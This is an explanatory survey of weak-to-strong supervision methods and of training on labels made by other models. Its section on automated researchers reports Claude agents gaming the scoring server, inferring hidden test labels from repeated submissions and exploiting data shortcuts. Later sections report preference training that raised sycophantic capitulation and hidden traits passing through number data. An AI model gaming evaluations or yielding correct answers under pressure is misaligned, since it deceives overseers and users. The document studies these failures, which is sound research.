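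The side experiment with AlexNet tested this concern. Its two students had been pretrained with DINO, which learns from pictures without labels, so they had never seen an example of the classification task. The researchers froze them and trained a linear classifier on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures. Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet.

This shows that a student does not need to have read the answers. But the knowledge was fairly accessible, since the pictures show the objects the model has to name, and people can name most of them. The experiment provides little evidence about whether weak labels could draw out an understanding that no person has. The chess results are less encouraging, because correct labels for easy puzzles did not help models with the hardest ones, although the pretraining data contained many games between good players.

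### How easy people are to imitate

The analogy is also weaker because models trained on human writing may easily reproduce human errors, a problem called imitation saliency. Pretraining data contains very little that resembles a small model's judgments on science questions, so the 2023 students may have avoided their teachers' errors partly because those errors were unfamiliar. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. Their finding that larger students copy fewer errors is therefore weak evidence that larger students would also copy fewer human errors, which larger models may be better at predicting.

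An extreme version of the experiment made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the weak teacher's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could then match all its training labels by repeating the verdict in the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. A real model would have to work out the human verdict, so the effect should be smaller. But the experiment shows that the original gains depended on imitation being difficult.

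The theories suggest that a language model may learn to reproduce human errors rather than correct them. In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed gain disappears if the student can represent everything the teacher does. In Somerstep and colleagues' framework, the teacher's errors must not resemble another concept, and "what most people would answer" may be such a concept for a model trained on human text. A model that can predict a human mistake may also be able to recognise it as a mistake, but naive fine-tuning rewards the model for repeating it.

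Human errors may also follow simpler rules than a small model's errors do. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. When they put all the errors on the longest examples, students learned the errors much faster than when the labels came from a weak model. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. Human labellers are known to favour long answers when judging preferences, so some of their errors probably resemble the length-based ones.

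It is unclear how much human error on difficult tasks is like this. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers often misjudged the same sentences, but a model might still find such shared errors hard to predict. Shi and colleagues also showed that people have knowledge that models lack. If complementary knowledge explains part of the weak-to-strong gain, human labels may be more useful than their accuracy suggests.

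### Choosing a method without the answers

People who judge work that nobody understands will also lack an advantage that the researchers' small models had, which was training on ground truth for exactly the task they were to label.

The researchers also used ground truth to choose and adjust their methods. On the language tasks, using ground truth to decide when to stop training gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than using weak labels. The choice of method mattered much more, since no method worked well in every setting. A method that succeeds on one dataset may also fail elsewhere. For example, methods that AI agents had developed on public data did not transfer to a production model.

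Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot fully replace ground truth here. They construct two situations with the same examples, the same teachers and the same trained students, but different correct answers. In one, learning from the first teacher reduces the squared error by 3, and in the other it increases the error by 1. A developer without correct labels could not tell the two situations apart. Comparing several teachers does not solve this, because disagreement cannot reveal an error they all share.

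A developer may not need many correct labels to choose between teachers. For linear students, the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, and does not grow with the size of the student's representation. This helps only where a proof checker, an experiment or a slow expert review can settle a few cases.

### Experiments with real people

Very few experiments have used real people as the weak teacher. A study of iterative label refinement, a method for repairing weak labels, includes one. Ordinary RLHF doesn't test whether a model can surpass its human teachers, even though people supply the labels, because there is usually no better judge to compare them.

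Burns and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having third-graders, aged about eight or nine, supervise the strongest available models. Their design also resembles an existing proposal called *sandwiching*, which uses people of different ability. For example, non-experts could label medical answers while doctors supplied the ground truth. One copy of a large model would learn from the non-experts' labels, and another from equally accurate labels produced by a small model. If the first copy repeated more of its teachers' mistakes, that would be evidence that human errors are easier to imitate than a small model's.

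The closest result so far is probably the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in which training against a reward model built on human verdicts made wrong answers more convincing. But the trained model was small and may have had little hidden knowledge to draw out. The experiment also combined weak labels with strong pressure to find flaws in the reward model, which the 2023 experiments did not include. It therefore cannot show whether a much stronger model would have learned the task or the readers' mistakes.

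## Selecting and repairing labels from a weak supervisor

Most of the methods in the 2023 experiments keep the weak labels and change how the student learns from them, but a developer can also change the labels. A supervisor who is right only 60% of the time still produces many correct labels, and a student trained only on those would have no wrong labels to copy. However, the developer has to find the correct labels without ground truth. The developer can also give the supervisor an easier task than labelling, such as choosing between two answers or pointing out what one of them lacks.

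### Trust functions

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters a weak teacher model's labels using the model's internal activations, which often indicate whether an answer is right even when the model expresses confidence in a wrong one. The teacher first answers questions from a related task with known answers. For each answer, the researchers record the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token and whether the answer was correct. A small neural network, the *trust function*, learns to predict correctness from these activations. The teacher then labels the task without known answers, the trust function scores each label from 0 to 1, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels. The filter adds little computation because the activations come from the same pass that produces the label.

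The next table shows how well the scores separated correct labels from wrong ones. Its middle column gives the probability that a correct label scores higher than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

| Task | Correct label scores higher than a wrong one | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on science and everyday life | 0.92 | 98% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 0.83 | 69% |
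| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

The researchers then trained students on equal numbers of unfiltered labels, trusted labels and ground-truth labels. The first eight rows below give the average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. The last four give accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning.

| Teacher → student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Ground truth |
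|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
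| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B (AIME) | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B (AIME) | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B (AIME) | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B (AIME) | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

In every row, students trained on trusted labels scored within one percentage point of students trained on ground truth. Ground truth was significantly better in four rows, and trusted labels in one. Trusted labels beat unfiltered labels by 6.2 points for the largest OLMo student, but often by only about one point for the Qwen students. A much simpler filter did nearly as well with Qwen on the multiple-choice tests. The researchers put five worked examples in the teacher's prompt and kept the answers the teacher then gave the highest probability. Students trained on those answers were never more than 0.6 points behind students trained on trusted labels.

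### Where to start measuring

The OLMo2-13B row shows how much the choice of measure matters. The teacher scores 43.1%, so the PGR with unfiltered labels is

$$\frac{74.7-43.1}{81.2-43.1} \approx 0.83,$$

which looks like a success. But the student scored 73.8% before any training, and that alone gives a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead report a measure called *recovery*, which starts from the untrained student:

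$$\frac{74.7-73.8}{81.2-73.8} \approx 12\%.$$

With trusted labels, PGR is 0.99 and recovery is 96%. Recovery makes the comparison with the untrained model that Somerstep and colleagues wanted.

A student's PGR may not show that training harmed it, as with the 2023 chess puzzles. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, training on unfiltered labels lowered the same student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, yet its PGR was 0.45. Training on trusted labels raised its accuracy to 78.8%. This one test accounts for 4.9 of the 6.2 points by which trusted labels beat unfiltered ones on average.

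There is some reason to doubt the OpenBookQA result, because the trust function may have learned from some of the same questions, with their true answers. The researchers trained it on MMLU's roughly 100,000 training questions, many of which come from older tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA. It then separated right labels from wrong ones perfectly on OpenBookQA and almost perfectly on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which is surprising for a teacher that gets only a third to a half of such questions right. On the two remaining tests, SciQ and SocialIQA, its scores were much less accurate (0.78 and 0.69), and filtering improved the largest OLMo student's results by only one to two points over unfiltered labels.

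A mathematics experiment with a Llama student gives better evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when many of their rewards are wrong, so good results with Qwen are weak evidence that the labels are good. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore had Gemma 3 1B teach Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the trust function on GSM8K's school problems and used it to select 500 of Gemma's answers to about 7,500 harder problems. Llama scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on unfiltered answers, 51.1% after training on the selected answers and 51.7% after training on ground-truth answers.

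### How much ground truth the filter needs

The trust function has to learn from true labels on some task. Training it on 100 labelled chess puzzles gave a separation of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for 1,000 puzzles and 0.96 for 50,000. The task also has to resemble the one the developer cares about. A trust function trained on chess puzzles and applied to multiple-choice questions scored 0.556, barely better than chance. A developer can easily find a similar labelled set for new multiple-choice questions, but for long policy reports, where people are more likely to be weak supervisors, the developer would first need a collection of reports that somebody had already judged correctly.

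The experiments also used ground truth to decide how many labels to keep. On the multiple-choice tests, this number was the number of questions the teacher had answered correctly, up to a maximum of 2,000. A developer without that information could check a sample of the labels and choose a cut-off from the results. If a fraction $\hat r$ of $n$ checked labels above some cut-off are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above it is no higher than

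$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For example, if 9 of 300 checked labels are wrong and $\delta$ is 0.1, the limit is 3% plus 6.2%, or 9.2%. In a chess test with 3,000 checked puzzles, the researchers chose the lowest cut-off that kept this limit below 10%. It retained 16.1% of the remaining labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to a cut-off fixed in advance, and the researchers had compared 3,000 possible cut-offs. After correcting for this, they could not guarantee an error rate below about 15%.

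People have no activations that a developer could record, so a trust function cannot filter human labels directly. A version for people would have to rely on other evidence, such as how long a labeller spent on an answer or how confident they felt. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that future research study noisy human labels.

### Filtered labels that beat ground truth

On chess puzzles, the largest Qwen student solved 44.1% after training on trusted labels from a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 39.9% after training on the same number of official solutions. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Greater overall accuracy cannot explain it, since about 5% of the trusted labels differed from the official solution. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the student still solved 43.6%. A developer with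 ground truth could have chosen the same puzzles.

The filter favours easier puzzles, which the teacher is more likely to solve, but this does not explain the result either. A random selection with the same mix of difficulties brought the largest student to only 35.9%, below the 38.1% it reached with unfiltered labels. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were good, and the chess program Stockfish often rated them above the official solution.

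The researchers then used each student as the next teacher, as in the bootstrapping experiments of 2023. After several steps, the largest student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 39.1% for a similar chain without filtering. Each step of the filtered chain needs true labels for a new trust function. Trusted labels did not beat official solutions in every model family. The largest OLMo student solved 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with official solutions.

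### Choosing examples that teach something new

A correct label teaches the student nothing if the teacher got it right by noticing something the student already knows. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) therefore look for examples that contain both an easy pattern, which teacher and student can both use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. They call the share of such examples in a dataset its *overlap density*.

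Suppose a weak spam filter recognises only the phrase "claim your prize", while a stronger model trained on its labels could also detect links that don't match a message's sender. When a message has both features, the filter correctly labels it spam, and the stronger model can learn that mismatched links go with spam. It can then recognise spam that never mentions a prize. A message with only the mismatched links gets an unreliable label, and one with only the phrase teaches the stronger model nothing beyond what the filter already recognises.

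These patterns aren't labelled in real data, so Shin and colleagues estimate them in two steps, neither of which needs ground truth. The method first treats examples on which the teacher has low confidence as containing only the hard pattern. It then compares the numerical representation of every other example with those of the low-confidence ones, and counts close matches as overlap.

Shin and colleagues tested this on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They varied the share of detected overlap examples in each training set from 0% to 100% while keeping its size fixed. Students generally became more accurate as the overlap increased. On some datasets the students approached the ceiling, but on others they stayed near the teacher's level or below it, which Shin and colleagues attribute to too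 few overlap examples or to mistakes in detecting them.

The estimated overlap varied widely between datasets. Of 5,000 Amazon reviews, about 3,850 counted as overlap and about 400 as containing only the hard pattern. Of 5,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data, the numbers were roughly 2,000 and 2,700. This may partly explain why weak labels often work worse for preferences than for sentiment. But a teacher may also have low confidence because the two answers are about equally good, in which case there is no hard pattern to learn.

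The same estimate can help a developer decide where to collect more data. Each round, the procedure draws a batch from the source $s$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{overlap examples found in } s}{\text{examples drawn from } s} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_s}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n_s$ is the number of times the procedure has already used that source. The second term gives rarely used sources another chance, in case their first batch was unrepresentative. With one source at 90% overlap, another at 10% and 25 rounds, an accurate detector would lead the procedure to the poorer source only about four times.

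Shin and colleagues ran this test and found that the selected data produced better students than randomly sampled data on Amazon reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. They don't expect an improvement on every dataset. They used their own detector to divide the data into a rich and a poor source, which made the test easier than telling real sources apart. A project with human labellers could try something similar by asking the labellers how confident they are, then looking for confident labels on examples that resemble the ones the labellers found difficult.

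### Replacing bad demonstrations

Demonstrations need a different kind of repair. Discarding a bad one also discards its prompt, and the supervisor may be unable to write a better answer. Since choosing between answers is easier, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to decide which demonstrations a model should rewrite. Each round of *iterative label refinement* has five steps:

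1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the base model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it did not train on, so that it cannot simply repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask the supervisor to choose between the existing demonstration and the model's answer.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the choices the supervisor was most confident about.
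5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the revised dataset.

The supervisor's choices don't have to be very reliable. If, for example, the models' answers to 1,000 demonstrations would correct 100 mistakes and introduce 80 new ones, accepting all the changes gains 20 correct answers. A supervisor who chooses correctly 70% of the time would accept 70 of the corrections and only 24 of the new mistakes, a gain of 46. In the experiments, replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the final model worse, so even an unreliable supervisor was useful.

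The usual way to use comparisons is to train the model on them. Ye and colleagues compared their label refinement method with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and small models supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. After fine-tuning on the demonstrations, DPO brought little or no further improvement, while label refinement helped in all four combinations of task and model.

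When DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, the model learned to exploit mistakes in the comparisons, but a strong penalty kept it from changing enough to unlearn mistakes from the demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this problem because each round starts again from the base model, which never learned those mistakes. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were always correct, so its failure is specific to weak supervision.

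### The test with real people

Ye and colleagues also tested the method with online workers. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each. Other workers then compared answers, taking 30 seconds to a minute per pair. In each of two rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 comparisons for each method, and they used the results to train Llama 3 70B.

One instruction was to explain the concept of a random forest, a machine learning method. The worker described it as a forest in nature that does not appear on maps. Another worker chose the model's correct explanation, which became the new demonstration. In both rounds, people preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time.

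Label refinement improved the model quickly in both rounds. DPO improved it slowly when the penalty was strong. When the penalty was weak, performance rose quickly and then levelled off. GPT-4o judged the final answers, so the comparison reflects its preferences, including any for answers that resemble a model's own.

The experiment shows that people who write poor demonstrations under time pressure can still help to improve them, but it is weaker evidence about people who cannot judge which answer is better. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons, probably because comparing answers to everyday instructions is easy even in a hurry. The readers in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, who had three minutes for a long passage, might instead have replaced good demonstrations with persuasive bad ones.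 In Ye and colleagues' experiment, people also accepted fewer replacements in the second round, so the benefit may shrink with further rounds. The study tested only DPO, and RLHF with a separate reward model might cope better with bad comparisons.

### Asking for criticism instead of a verdict

Someone who cannot tell which of two proofs is correct may still notice that one of them never considers negative numbers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can be as general as a reminder to check a boundary case, as long as it isn't misleading.

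A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 43 of 60 AIME problems alone and 45 after comments from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved only 24 alone. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, comments from a smaller Phi-4 model raised the strong model's accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, accuracy rose much more, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

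Some of these gains probably come from the chance to revise, regardless of the comment. When Jin and colleagues let the strong model try each IFEval problem 16 times, it got 77.8% of them right at least once without comments and 90.8% with them. It still got 88.0% right when they reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. Asking the strong model to check its own answer might have produced much of the same improvement. Bad comments were more harmful on the science questions, where they reduced the share solved within four attempts to 68.2%, from 74.7% without comments.

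The researchers therefore train only on comments that are relevant and useful and that lead to a correct revised answer. They train the strong model to answer without a comment as it would have answered with one. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions similar to those in GPQA Diamond, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. A developer would need a separate set of questions with known answers to tell when to stop training.

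The filter also needs correct answers to check each revision, and a developer who has them could train on them directly. Jin and colleagues don't compare their method with training on weak labels for the same questions, so it is unclear whether a weak supervisor's criticism is more useful than its labels. The idea may be most useful when combined with a person's judgement. A reviewer who can't assess a whole program could report a missing case, then confirm that the revised program handles it.

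### Letting AI agents search for a method

Weak labels can be weighted, corrected and selected in many ways, and choosing among these methods is itself a research problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy ran experiments in its own isolated computing environment and shared its findings with the others. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 by tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

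Some of the agents' methods combine ideas that appear separately elsewhere in this section. One, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's activations that predicts the same preferred reply whichever reply comes first, then gives more weight in training to examples where that prediction matches the teacher's label. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, selects the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own representation of the data. It is called "overlap density", like the method of Shin and colleagues, but its calculation is different and, for example, checks whether similar examples have the same label.

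Another method corrects the labels with Bayes' rule, and had a PGR of 0.78. If $y$ is the correct label for example $x$ and $\tilde y$ is the teacher's label, then

$$P(y \mid \tilde y, x) \propto P(\tilde y \mid y, x)\, P(y \mid x).$$

The last term is the strong model's prediction before training, and $P(\tilde y \mid y, x)$ describes how often the teacher errs on examples like this one. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, A still has a 73% chance of being better, so the corrected label favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 31%, so the method keeps the teacher's label. The method estimates the teacher's error rates without ground truth, using signals such as the teacher's confidence and whether its label matches the strong model's prediction.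 It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the student's answers to improve the estimates.

No single method used ground truth in training, but the agents relied on it indirectly when searching for methods. They could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the true label. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten.

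The agents also found shortcuts in the data that made the weak teacher unnecessary. On mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually correct. On programming problems, one agent grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them, then worked out which groups were usually right. Others ran the programs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Testing on harder problems may not expose the shortcuts, because harder problems often contain the same regularities.

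New datasets are a better test of whether the methods themselves work. The agents had developed their methods on chat data, and the researchers applied two of these methods to mathematics and programming, adjusting only the settings. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where people had achieved about half that. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming, because it relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

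The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its own data on which replies people find helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account it was the Bayesian correction, which had a PGR of 0.78. It is unknown how the method that reached 0.97 would have performed. The correction failed because the base model's initial predictions about these replies were too weak to outweigh the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those predictions poorly, since they only asked the model to pick A or B, without letting it reason first.

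In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a later project that gave agents ten faults in model behaviour to reduce, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults significantly. But the researchers chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measure them, so the agents again had scores to guide them. For a task that people cannot judge, a developer would have to search for a method on a similar task with known answers, and that method might not work on the original task.

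## Training data labelled by another model

When people judge a task poorly, a developer may have a model that judges it better. That model can supply most of the labels while people write its instructions and check samples. This is fast and cheap, but the model applies the same biases to every example, so its mistakes tend to be systematic, and a student model trained on the labels can learn to repeat them.

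### Judging answers against written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced many human judgements about harmful answers with a model's. People write a list of principles, for instance that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one principle and rewrites it. The rewritten answers serve as demonstrations. In a second stage, the model compares two answers and picks the one that follows a principle better. These choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

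People still set the target by writing the principles. The model follows these when it labels answers, much as InstructGPT's contractors followed their instructions. OpenTrain AI's *RLAIF vs RLHF* describes the method as compressing human intent into a written constitution. Any set of 10,000 answers will include cases that the people who wrote the principles did not foresee, and with this method only the model reads them.

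Researchers soon compared this kind of training, which they called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), with ordinary RLHF. OpenTrain AI, a labelling vendor with a commercial interest in human work, accepts that one such experiment showed models replacing a large block of human preference labels in some settings. People still decided whether the trained model had improved, and the researchers advised treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. Anthropic has continued to use a mixture of human feedback and Constitutional AI, according to its documentation for Claude 4 and its 2026 constitution.

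### Copying a stronger model's answers

A stronger model can also write demonstrations for a student to reproduce. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this more fully than most developers do, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, learned from demonstrations for about 2.15 million prompts. Where the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the team replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1. To teach the model to use software tools, the team had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write about 200,000 complete exchanges, including the user's requests and the software's replies.

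Models also wrote some of the automatic checks. For many programming problems, a model produced both a solution and a set of tests. The team kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then discarded the tests the solution had failed. If the model misread the problem the same way both times, the wrong solution would pass the wrong tests, and the team would keep both.

Training a student model on a teacher's answers can stop helping even when the teacher is much better. A development version of the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. Further fine-tuning on Qwen's answers lowered the student's average to 64.5, and its score fell on every benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned from better answers at an earlier stage.

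A student may also pick up traits that aren't visible in the data it copies. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests their experiment. In it, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

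If this happened generally, nobody could establish that a model's labels were safe to train on by inspecting them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed it. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

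These tests cover small open models, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not say how that service works. The paper's title may therefore be too strong, though number sequences probably pose little risk to a developer who trains all of a model's parameters.

### Preferring a weak model's answers to a weaker one's

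The Qwen answers harmed Olmo 3 Think when used as demonstrations, but helped when the team paired them with worse answers. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the student's average from 70.3 to 72.9. The labels were based entirely on the sizes of the models, and no human or model compared the two answers to any prompt.

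This recipe comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write something better than both. In a toy test, a Llama model's answers initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. Training the model to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it.

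The student model evidently learned a tendency from its training data and took it further than the data did. This is useful if the tendency is to be more accurate, but a nuisance if it is to use more headings.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. Its original preference data used answers from large models and scores from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. The next table shows averages over 11 benchmarks, with each small model's own average in brackets.

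| Source of preferred answers | Source of rejected answers | Tülu's average |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Best answer from large models, by GPT-4o's scores | A lower-scoring answer | 63.0 |

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs from the two larger Qwen models. Training on GPT-4o's choices gave a score of 62.9, no better than training on the rule's. The quality gap between the two answers mattered more. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse. Both used preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from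 models far better than the student, so training pushed the student away from good answers.

A proof for a simple classifier shows how two bad teachers can help a better student. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's parameters and the true ones, so that its accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Write $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. The theorem requires

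$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's own errors. If this holds and the classifier has enough parameters, a suitable amount of training improves the student with high probability. Take a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.6$, which is right about 70% of the time, and teachers with $\alpha_c = 0.3$ and $\alpha_r = 0.1$, which are right about 60% and 53% of the time. The student can still improve as long as $s$ is below about 0.21.

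For randomly chosen teachers in high dimensions, $s$ is close to zero. Language models are not chosen at random in this sense, since they learn from much of the same text, and the theorem does not give the size of $s$ for them.

### What else distinguishes the two models

A fixed pair of models differs in more than quality. If the larger one uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points become evidence of the right label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how often such a feature alone identifies the preferred answer:

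$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models show the feature. In the bullet-point example the result is 75%, and collecting more pairs from the same models won't reduce it. With many generators, the model that uses bullet points more often sometimes writes the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points become a weaker clue to which answer is preferred.

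In their experiments, OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points from preference data in which a judge ranked answers from many models, but lost 0.1 points on average with data from single pairs of models. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with single pairs. Geng and colleagues got good results from single pairs with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the disagreement. Adding more generators recovered part of the loss for most students, even without a judge.

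Two models can also differ in how they behave towards users. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often models abandon a correct answer under pressure. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, then objected with replies such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

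Most of the increase came from the large-over-small pairs. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the training rewards whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred reduced the rate to 0.6%.

Inspecting the data would not have revealed anything wrong. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly helped. This is more worrying than the result with number sequences, because it happened in a released model that its developers had trained in the ordinary way.

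A developer can estimate the student's rate of giving in before generating any data, though, by measuring both teachers' rates. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates predicted the student's rate well ($R^2 = 0.76$).

### Models as judges

For the other half of Olmo 3 Instruct's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, models from a pool of 23 answered each prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter student.

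| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answering models | 55.4 |
| The same, with some weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large-over-small pairs only | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 |

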